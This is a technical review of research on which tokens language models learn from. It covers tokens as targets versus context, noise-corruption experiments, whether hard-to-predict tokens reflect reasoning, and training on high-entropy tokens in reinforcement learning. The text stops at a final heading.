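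This is compatible with PreSelect's success. Shum and colleagues' model made a single pass over 300 billion unselected tokens. For Mohri and colleagues' model of the same size, unfiltered text gave better results only after ten passes over a pool one-thirtieth as large. With this much text and a model this small, selected data should still give better results than unfiltered text.

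## What a token teaches as a target and as context

In ordinary training, a language model learns both to predict each token (the token's target role) and to use it when predicting later tokens (its context role). A token's own loss measures only the target role, because any benefit or harm from the context role appears in the losses of later tokens. Data-selection methods such as Rho-1, which picks tokens by excess loss, stop training the model to predict the tokens they skip but keep those tokens in the model's input.

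The same division exists in the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the parameters. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, wrote it as

∇L ∝ Σ_i [ ∇_i ℓ_i + Σ_(j>i) ∇_i ℓ_j ],

where ℓ_j is the loss on the prediction made at position j, and ∇_i is the part of the gradient that passes through the model's computation at position i. The term ∇_i ℓ_i improves the prediction made at position i, while the inner sum improves what that position stores for later predictions. Monea and colleagues suspected that these two jobs interfere with each other, so they gave each prediction its own extra step of computation. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, this lowered the validation loss from 2.458 to 2.390. A control with the same extra computation but no separation reached 2.410, so separating the jobs accounts for only about 0.02 of the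 gain.

### Influence functions

An earlier way to separate the two roles uses influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if a developer added a particular sequence to its training data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The influence of a training sequence z on the model's answer to a query is approximately

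∇log p(answer)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇log p(z).

Here ∇log p(z) is the direction in which training on z moves the parameters, and ∇log p(answer) is the direction that makes the answer more probable. The matrix G describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and λ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. Influence is high when training on z makes the answer more probable.

The gradient ∇log p(z) is a sum with one term per predicted token, so a token's influence as a target is the contribution of its own term. To measure its influence as context, Grosse and colleagues rescaled the token's embedding slightly and calculated how the whole gradient changed, though they said they had found no fully satisfying way to define removing an input. One of their queries paired the prompt "Water is composed of" with the completion "hydrogen and oxygen". In the most influential training passage,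 which contained nearly the same sentence, "water" had the most influence as context and "hydrogen" had the most as a target.

Another of their experiments shows how much the roles of target and context matter. They invented Zorald Pfaff, first president of the Republic of Astrobia, and measured how much different sentences about him influenced a query that gives the office and asks for the name. Sentences that mentioned the office before the name had high influence. When the name came first, influence was much lower, and deleting the office made no difference. The model could learn to produce the name from the office only if the name was a target and the office was context.

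These are estimates of small changes to a finished model, and Grosse and colleagues expected them to miss larger reorganizations during training. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked several such methods by retraining small models on controlled data. The examples the methods picked out were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or grammatical pattern in question.

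### Corrupting one role at a time

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, separated the roles by training models on text with errors in it. They wrote the training objective with two copies of the text, a context stream c and a target stream y:

L(θ; c, y) = Σ_i −log p_θ(y_i | c_(<i)).

In ordinary training, both streams are the original text x. Yuan and colleagues made a corrupted copy, x̃, by replacing about 10% of the tokens, and used it in one or both streams. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris, on the Seine", and the corrupted copy has "Lyon" in place of "Paris".

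| Condition | Context | Targets | Word the model learns to predict after "is" | Word it reads when predicting the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | x | x | Paris | Paris |
| Target-only noise | x | x̃ | Lyon | Paris |
| Context-only noise | x̃ | x | Paris | Lyon |
| Noise in both roles | x̃ | x̃ | Lyon | Lyon |

Yuan and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the replacements. Random replacements came from anywhere in the vocabulary. For predictable replacements, a small language model ranked the possible next tokens given the preceding text, and the researchers drew a complete word from those ranked 10th to 50th. They left out the top ranks because these often contain the original token or a close variant. Neither method used the text that followed.

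At 128 positions, a model trained on clean text had an average loss of 17.4 nats on the random replacements, 6.6 on the predictable replacements and 4.0 on the original tokens. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 36 million, 1 in 740 and 1 in 55.

### Less harmful as targets, more harmful as context

Yuan and colleagues measured damage as the increase in loss on clean held-out text, compared with a model trained on clean text. When the replacements served as both targets and context, random and predictable ones did similar damage, although their own losses differed by almost 11 nats. Predictable replacements did less damage than random ones as targets, but more as context.

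This reversal appeared in three families of models:

| Model | Parameters | Training | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | 774 million | From scratch, on general web text | 9 billion |
| SmolLM2 | 135 million to 1.7 billion | From scratch, on educational web text | 1 to 10 billion |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 and 4 billion | Further training of a pretrained model, on educational web text | About 1 billion |

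When Yuan and colleagues replaced 10% of tokens, predictable replacements did 0.06 to 0.09 nats less damage than random ones as targets, but 0.04 to 0.07 nats more as context. With 3% replaced, the differences shrank to 0.03 and 0.01 nats. They repeated two of the settings with three random seeds, and in every run predictable replacements did less damage as targets and more as context.

The effect also appeared across nearly all the test text. Yuan and colleagues divided the held-out text for GPT-2-large into 19,531 windows and compared the context-only model with the target-only model on each. The context-only model was worse on 95.1% of windows with predictable replacements and better on 99.6% with random ones. They tested the same few models on every window, so the results are not thousands of independent replications.

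A model trained on noise can have a higher loss without having learned less. If a tenth of the targets are random, a model that minimizes its training loss has to reserve a tenth of its probability for noise. That alone raises its loss on clean text by about −ln(0.9), or 0.105 nats, even if its predictions are otherwise just as good. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, report that GPT-2's test loss rose from 2.87 to 3.59 when half the tokens were corrupted. Yuan and colleagues describe this as corruption of targets only. The increase of 0.72 is close to −ln(0.5), or 0.69, so nearly all of it may come from the probability reserved for noise. When replacements are predictable rather than random, some of the reserved probability goes to plausible words that are sometimes correct, so the loss rises less. This could explain much of the difference between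 the two kinds of replacement as targets.

A similar argument may explain the damage that plausible errors do as context. A random word in a sentence is obviously out of place, so a model can learn to ignore it and still rely on the other words. "Lyon" after "The capital of France is" fits the sentence, so a model often trained on such errors may learn to rely less on every word. Consistent with this, noise that is easy to recognize does little harm. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (Ru, Xie and colleagues, 2025), adding strings of random tokens to GPT-2's training data raised the loss on clean text by only about 1% when they made up 20% of the data.

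Errors in the context can even be useful. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a small model repeatedly on the same 75 million tokens. With clean text, its validation loss fell to a minimum of 4.015 after 16 passes, then rose as the model memorized the text. Replacing 15% of the context tokens with random ones, while keeping the targets clean, lowered the minimum to 3.841. The harm from a corrupted token therefore also depends on how often the model sees the same text.

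### Fit with the text before and after

The predictable replacements fitted the text before them, but fitted the text after them only by chance. Yuan and colleagues therefore varied the two kinds of fit separately. For candidate words of similar frequency, they used a small language model to measure how probable each word was given the preceding text, and how well the model predicted the next 16 tokens once the word was in place. They used these scores to build four sets of replacements at the same 102 million positions, one for each combination of good or poor fit with the text before and after. In the example about France, "Lyon" fits the text before it but not "on the Seine", while "Rouen", which is on the Seine, fits both.

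They trained a SmolLM2 model with 1.7 billion parameters on each set, once with the errors as targets and once with the errors as context. As targets, replacement words that fitted the preceding text did less damage, and the reduction was about the same whether or not they fitted what followed. As context, replacements that fitted the preceding text did slightly less damage than other replacements if they also fitted what followed, and more damage if they didn't. A replacement's own loss depends only on its fit with the preceding text, so it can predict the damage the replacement does as a target but not as context. Each condition had only one run, so the slight reduction in damage as context is less certain than the larger effects.

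Text written by a language model is an extreme case, because the model chooses each word to fit the text so far, then writes a continuation to fit that word. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-2-medium replace 32-token stretches of human text. When the model always chose its most probable token, its average loss on its own text was 1.2 nats, but its loss on the first human token afterwards rose by 9.6 nats. Random tokens had a loss of 13.6 nats but raised the loss on the next human token by only 6.4.

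In training, generated text again did less damage than random tokens as targets and more as context. When the tokens served as both, generated text did less damage. Text made of the most probable tokens did 0.018 nats of damage, compared with 0.025 for random tokens in the matching run, and sampled text did 0.009, compared with 0.028.

An error can do harm even when the text after it is consistent with it, because it can teach the model a wrong calculation. In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) fine-tuned models on step-by-step solutions to algorithmic problems. The models tolerated many local errors added after the solution was complete, but did much worse with fewer errors that carried through into later steps.

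### Masking the loss or marking the token

If a developer knew exactly which tokens were wrong, the obvious response would be to mask their losses. Yuan and colleagues tested this with predictable replacements in both roles, giving the training procedure the exact positions of the errors. They measured how much of the damage each remedy removed:

(loss with noise − loss with remedy) / (loss with noise − loss with clean text).

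Masking made GPT-2-large slightly worse (it recovered −13% of the damage) and left SmolLM2 about the same (−0.3%). This is somewhat surprising, since masking should at least have removed the damage the errors did as targets. One possible reason is that it also left the model with about a tenth fewer targets.

The alternative was to keep the loss on every token and mark the wrong tokens in the input. Yuan and colleagues added one learned vector to the embedding of each wrong token and another to the embedding of each correct one. The model receives a token's mark only after predicting that token, so the mark can affect only later predictions. During testing, they marked every token as correct. The method recovered 39% of the damage in GPT-2-large and 41% in SmolLM2. Marks at random positions recovered −1% in GPT-2-large, so the benefit depended on marking the actual errors. The result also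 fits the idea that unmarked errors train a model to rely less on its context, since the marks let it distinguish reliable tokens from unreliable ones.

Yuan and colleagues made this comparison only with predictable replacements. Masking may work better for random strings, because they do more of their damage as targets. Selection by excess loss is designed to skip random strings, among other tokens. Developers also rarely know exactly which words in a web page are wrong.

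### What this implies for easy tokens

A token with a low loss may still be valuable as context for predicting later tokens. The tenth mention of a surname in a biography is easy to predict, so its loss would be near zero, but the model can use it to work out whom the next sentence is about.

The corruption experiments don't measure how much such tokens contribute, though, because a false token can do harm that a missing one wouldn't. Also, the predictable replacements, at 6.6 nats, were easier to predict than random ones but harder than the words they replaced, and far harder than the tokens near zero loss that selection methods usually skip.

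The experiments also do not refute the claim that a model can learn from few targets. Rho-1's success suggests that many tokens are unnecessary as targets, but it does not show whether the model needs them as context.

Some evidence from uncorrupted text suggests that a token's role as context helps to identify useful tokens. In *AlphaToken*, Liu, Wu and Du (2026) fine-tuned models on programming examples, using only half of the response tokens as targets. They scored each token by whether training on it would push the parameters in a useful direction, counting both the gradient from its own loss and the gradient that reached it from the losses on later tokens. For the open model Gemma-3-4B, the average of its programming test score and its mean score on four general tests was 56.21 when they used both gradients, 54.72 with only the token's own loss, and 52.94 with only later losses. A token's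 own loss was the better guide of the two, but adding the later losses improved the result.

Even here, a token's role as context only helped to choose the targets, and the model still read every token. To find out what clean, easy tokens contribute as context, researchers would have to compare removing them from the text with keeping them and masking their losses. Experiments on medical text have made this comparison, but with tokens chosen by subject rather than by how easy they were to predict.

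## Whether hard-to-predict tokens require reasoning

Experiments that select or corrupt tokens can sort them by loss or entropy, but they don't show why a token is hard to predict. Predicting it may take several steps of inference, or the writer may have picked one of several suitable words. Reasoning first should help a model much more in the first case than in the second. Researchers can test this by letting a model write a chain of thought, a passage of its own reasoning, before it predicts the next token of an existing text.

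### Thinking after every token

*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik et al., 2024) trained the open model Mistral 7B to write a short thought after every token of mathematical web pages. The model wrote several alternative thoughts at each position, and training reinforced those that made the next few tokens of the real text more probable than the others did. A small extra network set the weight given to the prediction made after each thought, which limited the damage from unhelpful thoughts.

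On average, the thoughts barely improved prediction. They left most tokens unaffected but made a small fraction of hard ones much easier to predict. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 5.9% to 10.9% without any training on such problems, and accuracy on a test of common-sense questions rose from 36.3% to 47.2%. The gains were smaller (to 8.1% and 42.6%) when Zelikman and colleagues trained on general web text instead. They had expected this because they thought technical pages would contain more tokens that benefit from reasoning.

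Some of the concentration of gains on hard tokens is unavoidable, because the loss on an easy token has little room to fall. Which hard tokens improved is more informative. In the example that Zelikman and colleagues inspected, thoughts helped most where the model had to recall something relevant, such as the name of a theorem, or begin the next step of a proof. One thought was mostly recall. It contained the equation for making magnesium nitride, which helped the model predict that the text would go on to describe heating the metal. Another was close to paraphrase, supplying the words "more difficult" just before the phrase "trickiest for students" appeared in the text.

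### Next-token prediction as a reasoning problem

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) developed a more direct version called Reinforcement Pre-Training, or RPT. It turns each position in a text into a problem with a checkable answer:

1. Cut the text off at some position and give the model everything before it.
2. Have the model make eight attempts, each consisting of a chain of thought and a final prediction.
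3. Give an attempt a reward of 1 if its prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary. Otherwise, give it 0.
4. Adjust the model to make the rewarded attempts more likely.

The text supplies the answers, so the method needs no human labels. But generating eight chains of thought per token takes a lot of compute, and if all eight succeed, the model has no difference between them to learn from. Dong and colleagues therefore used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to calculate the entropy over the 16 most probable next tokens at each position, and dropped the easy positions, where entropy was low.

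The training text was 4,428 competition math problems with their solutions. The starting model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had already learned to reason at length. Dong and colleagues tested on 200 held-out samples and labeled positions easy if the starting model's entropy was above 0.5, medium if it was above 1.0 and hard if it was above 1.5. These sets are nested, so the "easy" set includes all the medium and hard positions and excludes tokens that are easy in the ordinary sense. The table shows how often each model predicted the next token correctly.

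| Model | Method | Easy (above 0.5) | Medium (above 1.0) | Hard (above 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Direct prediction | 41.90% | 30.03% | 20.65% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Direct prediction | 41.60% | 29.46% | 20.43% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Reasoning first | 3.31% | 1.66% | 1.41% |
| RPT-14B | Reasoning first | 45.11% | 33.56% | 23.75% |

The third row is low because the starting model had learned to solve problems rather than predict how a text continues. In a separate trial, rewording the prompt could double its accuracy, from 3% to 6%. Much of the rise from 3.31% to 45.11% therefore reflects learning an unfamiliar task. The fairer comparison is with the same model's direct predictions, which RPT beat by 3.5 points on the easy set, 4.1 on the medium set and 3.3 on the hard set.

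If hard tokens were mainly reasoning tokens, we would expect the gain to grow with difficulty. Relative to the direct model's accuracy, the gain did grow, from 8% on the easy set to 16% on the hard set. But the direct model also made more errors on the hard set, and RPT eliminated about 4% of them, compared with 6% on the easy set. After training, the model was still wrong at three quarters of the hard positions, even though it could reason for thousands of tokens.

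Even the 3.3-point gain may not come entirely from reasoning. The comparison does not include the trained model predicting directly, so some of the gain could come from 1,000 steps of practice on this kind of text. RPT-14B was also about as accurate as a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, which suggests that extra knowledge can produce gains of this size too.

The chains of thought also show that "reasoning about the next token" can be quite simple. In one example, a text about the magnitude of vectors breaks off after "go over some". The chain of thought lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" as candidates and discusses what textbooks usually do at this point, which is a sensible way to guess the next word but involves no mathematics. Compared with the starting model's solutions to problems, RPT-14B's chains of thought used 162% more words associated with hypotheses, such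 as "probably", and 26% more words associated with deduction.

The practice carried over to other tasks. When both models reasoned before answering, RPT-14B scored 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 68.9% for the starting model. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, it scored 39.0% compared with 36.1%.

It is less clear that choosing uncertain positions was important. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, rewarded thoughts at one randomly chosen token per document, without an entropy filter. Their reward was

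r = log p(x | context, thought) − log p̄(x | context),

where x is the real next token, p is the model's probability after the thought, and p̄ is the probability from a slightly older average of the model that does not think. On average, this reward equals the reduction in loss from thinking. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, with the same computation and the same number of rewarded tokens, this method averaged 42.9% on mathematics and science tests, compared with 35.7% for RPT. It also worked on question-and-answer text drawn from web pages, raising the average from 34.2% to 42.1%.

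Hatamizadeh and colleagues showed that a model can learn to reason from next-token prediction without anyone first picking out the hard tokens. They changed the reward as well as the choice of tokens, so their result doesn't show that random positions are better than uncertain ones. Some later work, such as *LoopRPT* (2026), still uses the entropy filter.

### Harder problems, lower average loss

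If loss measured how much reasoning a text requires, solutions to hard problems should have a higher loss than solutions to easy ones. Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Token Divergence*, tested this on the MATH benchmark, whose problems have worked solutions and difficulty ratings from 1 to 5. They measured the average loss of MiMo-7B, an open model, on each solution.

The correlation between average loss and difficulty was −0.25, so the solutions to harder problems were slightly easier to predict per token. For solutions that the model wrote itself, the correlation was −0.16. Both correlations are weak (−0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation), but their sign is the opposite of what we would expect if high loss indicated reasoning. They also fit Millidge's observation that challenging mathematics is often easier for good models to predict than random web text.

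Total loss rose with difficulty because harder problems have longer solutions. Suppose a simple problem takes 100 tokens at an average loss of 0.6 nats per token, and a difficult one takes 300 tokens at 0.5. The total rises from 60 nats to 150 even though the average falls. A filter that ranks documents by average loss would put the simple solution above the difficult one.

Herrmann and colleagues proposed measuring computation instead. Some models have a small auxiliary module, here a single layer, that tries to anticipate the full model's next prediction. The multiple token divergence is

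KL(π ‖ π_short),

where π is the full model's distribution over next tokens and π_short is the small module's. If the two agree, a cheap shortcut was enough. This measure had a positive correlation with difficulty, of 0.18. In small models trained from scratch, it was low for random tokens, which have high loss but require no real computation, and high for sequences whose rules the model had to work out from the context. It is still an imperfect measure of reasoning, since the shortcut can also fail on a simple pattern that is slightly too much for one layer.

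Loss still carries some information about reasoning. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem, the solution with the lower average loss was the correct one 73% of the time, while choosing by divergence picked the correct solution 67% of the time. A low loss can be a sign that an argument is going well without being a sign that it was easy to find.

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) faced a related issue when selecting training data in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*. They wanted to find difficult problems among long reasoning traces, which are chains of thought written by another model, some up to 91,000 tokens long. They argue that the loss over a whole trace mostly reflects chance and style, which obscure the few steps that show how difficult the problem is.

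They solved this by using only the first 100 tokens and measuring the loss after adding enough random noise to the model's parameters to double or triple it. On medical questions, this loss tracked difficulty better than the length of the trace did, although the difficulty ratings came from another language model. In a test with 1,000 selected training examples, adding this filter to random selection raised average accuracy on ten medical benchmarks from 54.1% to 55.0%.

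In those first 100 tokens, the model typically restates the problem and picks out its important points, so the loss that best indicated difficulty came before the main deductions. Jin and colleagues suggest that noise disrupts a model's ability to understand difficult problems more than simple ones, and that the effect appears as soon as the model tries to summarize the problem.

### Changes of direction and routine steps

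In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied where the loss falls within a reasoning trace by fine-tuning four models on solutions to about 500,000 math problems. They made two training sets from the same problems, one with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and the other with solutions written by gpt-oss-120b, and kept only solutions with correct final answers.

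The DeepSeek-R1 solutions were much easier to fit. Training loss on them fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 nats, compared with about 0.6 for the gpt-oss solutions. Yet every model did better on average after training on the gpt-oss solutions.

| Model | Trained on DeepSeek-R1 solutions | Trained on gpt-oss solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
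| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |

The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Longer training did not close the gap, and neither did letting the models write longer answers.

Loss varied widely between tokens. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B had a loss below 0.1 nats on about 55% of tokens. After fine-tuning, it had a loss that low on about 75% of tokens in the DeepSeek-R1 solutions. The most frequent words among the 10% of tokens with the highest loss were ones that direct the reasoning. In the DeepSeek-R1 solutions these included "Perhaps" and "Another", which often introduce a new approach, and in the gpt-oss solutions they included "Thus" and "yields", which continue the current one. Routine calculations such as "3 + 2 = 5" had a low loss.

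*ReQAT* (2026) reports a similar split by entropy among 1.5 million tokens generated by reasoning models. Digits and operators dominated the low-entropy tokens, while connecting phrases were unusually common among the high-entropy ones.

This supports a version of the hypothesis in which hard tokens mark decisions about how to proceed. But the most frequent words in a group can still be a minority of it, and Li and colleagues did not report what share of the high-loss tokens were such decisions. "Perhaps" can also be hard to predict only because "Maybe" would have worked equally well.

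Having more of these words did not always help. Li and colleagues ranked the DeepSeek-R1 solutions by the proportion of steps containing words such as "Perhaps" and "Alternatively". Training Qwen3-8B on the lower half raised its average score from 57.4% to 59.6%, while training on the upper half lowered it to 56.2%. They attribute this to solutions that keep proposing new ideas without following them through, a pattern the trained model then learned. A high-loss word can therefore mark a real change of direction that does not help solve the problem.

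### Why an essential calculation can be easy to predict

Suppose a text contains "47 × 36 =" and the next token is "1692". If a model must predict that token immediately and splits its probability equally among 50 answers, including the correct one, its loss is ln 50, or about 3.9 nats.

Now suppose the writer shows the work:

47 × 30 = 1410, 47 × 6 = 282, 1410 + 282 = 1692.

Each result now requires only a small operation on numbers already in the text. If the model gives each result a probability of 0.99, its loss on each is 0.01 nats. The final answer is the same and just as important, but its loss has fallen by a factor of nearly 400 because the model has spread the computation over many tokens.

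The writer's choice of method remains uncertain. They could split 36 into 30 and 6, or multiply 47 by 40 and subtract 4 × 47. If a model assigns equal probability to three methods, the token that reveals the choice has a loss of 1.1 nats, which is more than the combined loss on all three results. The hardest token to predict is then one where several choices would have worked, and the results are the easiest because each has only one correct value.

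*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* gives an extreme case.

In that 2025 paper, a model trained from scratch had to determine whether a string of 50 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. During ordinary next-token training, its accuracy stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing. When reinforcement learning then rewarded correct final answers, accuracy rose at once and the model's answers grew longer. A direct guess has a loss of 0.69 nats. A running tally requires all 50 steps, but each is easy because the model only has to combine the last entry with one new bit.

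The loss on a reasoning token depends on how much the writer has left out. Textbooks and proofs skip steps that readers can fill in, and the token after a skipped step can be very hard to predict for a model that can't work through the missing step first. In a long reasoning trace that includes almost every step, the same token may have a loss close to zero.

### How many hard tokens are reasoning tokens

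No study has sorted a large sample of hard tokens by the reason they are hard. The closest thing to an estimate comes from Dong and colleagues' hard set, where thinking before predicting, together with the training this required, raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, a net correction of about one in 24 of the direct model's errors.

This figure could be too low. It doesn't count tokens that thinking made more probable without making them the model's first choice, or tokens that the model already predicted correctly by reasoning within its layers. A better reasoner might also have corrected more errors. But the figure could also be too high, because it includes good guesses about wording and any benefit from practice, and it comes from competition mathematics, where reasoning tokens should be unusually common. The evidence therefore supports an estimate that a few percent of hard tokens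 in mathematical text are reasoning tokens, with a wide margin of error, but not the claim that most are. Quiet-STaR's smaller gains on general web text suggest that the share is lower there.

The other hard tokens are hard for several reasons, and thinking helps with only some of them.

| Why the token is hard | Example | Does thinking help? |
|---|---|---|
| The writer skipped a step | The result of a calculation not shown | Yes, if the model can do the step |
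| The model has not recalled a fact it knows | The name of a relevant theorem | Sometimes |
| The model never memorized the fact | An obscure person's birthplace | Rarely, unless the text contains clues |
| The writer had a choice of words | "steps" where "examples" would also fit | A little, by narrowing the options |
| The text is random | Digits of a serial number | No |

Tokens that are hard to predict because the model lacks a fact are the easiest to mistake for tokens that require reasoning. A larger model can often predict both kinds, and models tend to think at length about both. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) measured how three models used their reasoning on factual questions. When a model did not know the fact, at least 98.8% of its reasoning tokens came before a wrong answer, compared with 6% to 18% when it did. Some of this is true by definition, since a fact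 counts as unknown partly because the model gets it wrong. But one model, Gemma-4-12B, also wrote more on unknown facts in Arabic than on known ones, averaging 1,062 tokens compared with 561. Reasoning length is therefore no better than loss at showing where reasoning is useful.

A filter that keeps only high-entropy positions will probably collect many word choices and missing facts along with the reasoning tokens. It will also discard most calculations the writer has worked out in full.

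## Reinforcement learning on the most uncertain tokens

The hardest words to predict in a written solution often introduce a new approach or direct the next step, but this doesn't show that a model learns more from them than from the routine calculations in between. Reinforcement learning allows a more direct test, because the model writes the solutions itself and researchers can choose which of its tokens to train on.

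In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a developer gives a pretrained model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with numerical answers. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the program gives each solution i a reward R_i of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. A common method then computes an advantage for each solution,

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

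If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the others have an advantage of −0.58. Training makes every token in a correct solution more probable and every token in an incorrect one less probable. The reward doesn't indicate which step was decisive, so a comma gets the same advantage as the tokens that express the key idea in the same solution.

### Training on a fifth of the tokens

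In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team and Tsinghua University tested whether a model needs to learn from all of these tokens. They first measured the entropy of the model's prediction at each position of a solution, using the probabilities the model assigns to every vocabulary item given the problem and the solution so far.

The researchers had Qwen3-8B solve problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and collected over a million tokens. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01, meaning the model gave one token a probability of more than 99.8%. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, which is about the entropy of a 60–40 choice between two tokens, so "high entropy" here includes many fairly ordinary choices.

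Among tokens that occurred more than 100 times, those with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "since", "suppose" and "assume". Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forks because a different choice there can lead to a different line of reasoning. For example, a solution that continues with "suppose" will try out an assumption, while one that continues with "however" will probably reconsider the last step.

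To test this interpretation, they varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Lowering it at the forks reduced AIME scores more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it elsewhere could make the model write nonsense, while raising it at the forks gave much better results. The second result would probably occur even if the forks had nothing to do with reasoning, because extra randomness where a model is 99.9% sure of a digit can do little except cause mistakes.

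For the training experiment, they kept the contribution of the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch and set the contribution of the rest to zero. The model still wrote complete solutions and read all of its own tokens, and the reward still depended on the final answer. They trained three base models, which had been through pretraining but not reinforcement learning, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts per question, first after training on all tokens and then after training on the top 20%.

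| Benchmark | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 33.3% → 34.6% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 55.8% → 63.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 25.4% → 26.3% | 38.1% → 42.9% | 45.6% → 56.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 77.8% → 77.2% | 89.5% → 91.6% | 91.9% → 94.2% |
| MATH500 | 89.2% → 89.7% | 92.2% → 93.6% | 94.4% → 94.9% |
| Minerva | 39.8% → 40.3% | 42.2% → 43.2% | 45.7% → 45.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 56.7% → 57.4% | 61.1% → 64.6% | 66.2% → 69.0% |
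| Average | 53.7% → 54.2% | 61.4% → 64.4% | 66.6% → 70.7% |

The average gain grew with model size, from 0.5 points to 3.0 and 4.1. The largest gains were on AIME, which has only 30 problems a year, so a gain of 11 points is about three problems. The models trained on the top 20% also wrote longer solutions, by 24% on average at 32 billion parameters and 61% at 14 billion. Some of the improvement may therefore come from writing more before answering.

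When Wang and colleagues instead trained the 8-billion-parameter model on the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy, its performance dropped substantially, even though it learned from four times as many tokens. The same model did about equally well when trained on the 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens with the highest entropy. For the two larger models, 10% was slightly worse than 20%, and using all tokens was clearly worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that using the top 20% helps because it keeps the model's overall entropy higher, so the model continues to try different approaches during training.

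Nearly all of this evidence comes from one family of models. Wang and colleagues also tried Llama 3.1 8B, but it solved only about 1% of the training problems, so they first had to fine-tune it on solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Training on the most uncertain 20% of tokens still worked better than training on all of them, but both AIME scores were so low that the team considered the result less convincing.

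### Why confident tokens contribute little

Part of the result follows from how the update works. If the model chose a token to which it had given probability p, the update changes that token's score (the number the model converts into a probability) in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.4 for p = 0.6 and 0.001 for p = 0.999. More than half of the tokens in the Qwen3-8B solutions were at positions where the model was nearly that confident or more, so they would usually contribute almost nothing even in ordinary training. If the proportions are similar during training, restricting updates to the most uncertain 20% of tokens mainly removes the influence of the roughly 30% that fall between these two groups.

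The exception is when the model picks an improbable token at a position where it was confident. Then 1 − p is close to 1, so the update is large even though the entropy is low. Such tokens are rare, but a later dispute centres on them.

### A random fifth does almost as well

The main comparisons by Wang and colleagues did not include a control using a random 20% of tokens. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this control with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*.

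| Tokens used for training | AIME | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.8% | 34.2% | 25.7% | 71.8% | 34.4% |
| Random 20% | 8.1% | 32.8% | 22.9% | 70.9% | 33.7% |
| High entropy only | 1.8% | 33.7% | 27.5% | 74.4% | 34.4% |

On average, training on high-entropy tokens did no better than training on all tokens. It beat training on a random selection by less than one point, which is within the variation between runs. On AIME it did worse than both. These results conflict with the claims that uncertain tokens account for nearly all of the gain and that they matter most on difficult problems. However, the experiment used different training problems and scoring rules from those of Wang and colleagues, and its AIME scores were far lower, so it isn't an exact replication.

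A random fifth of the tokens contains only about a fifth of the high-entropy tokens, which is about 4% of all tokens. If the model learns mainly from high-entropy tokens, it doesn't need most of them.

Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, explain why random selection can work. They keep each token with some probability q and divide its contribution to the update by q. With q = 0.5, about half the tokens remain and each counts double, so the expected update is the same as with all tokens:

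0.5 × (g / 0.5) + 0.5 × 0 = g,

where g is the token's ordinary contribution. The cost is more noise, since the average squared size of each contribution rises by a factor of 1/q. In their experiments, training on half the tokens matched training on all of them. A version that kept a random length from the start of each solution also cut the time spent on training computations by 29% for Qwen3-8B, because the model no longer had to process the rest.

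So a model can learn from few tokens simply because the updates from different tokens are redundant. The best evidence that high-entropy tokens are special is two results in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that redundancy can't explain: the larger models did better when trained on the top 20% of tokens by entropy than on all tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter model did badly when trained on the bottom 80%.

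The first of those results seems to depend on model size. *Which Tokens Matter?* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the top-20% experiment with three smaller models from the older Qwen2.5 family. The rule lowered average accuracy from 12.2% to 11.6% at 1.5 billion parameters and from 18.5% to 17.9% at 3 billion, but raised it from 29.1% to 29.9% at 7 billion. These differences are small, and each comes from a single training run. They fit the trend of larger models benefiting more, but neither this study nor the table above covers the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, where the original gains were largest.

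### The dispute over improbable tokens

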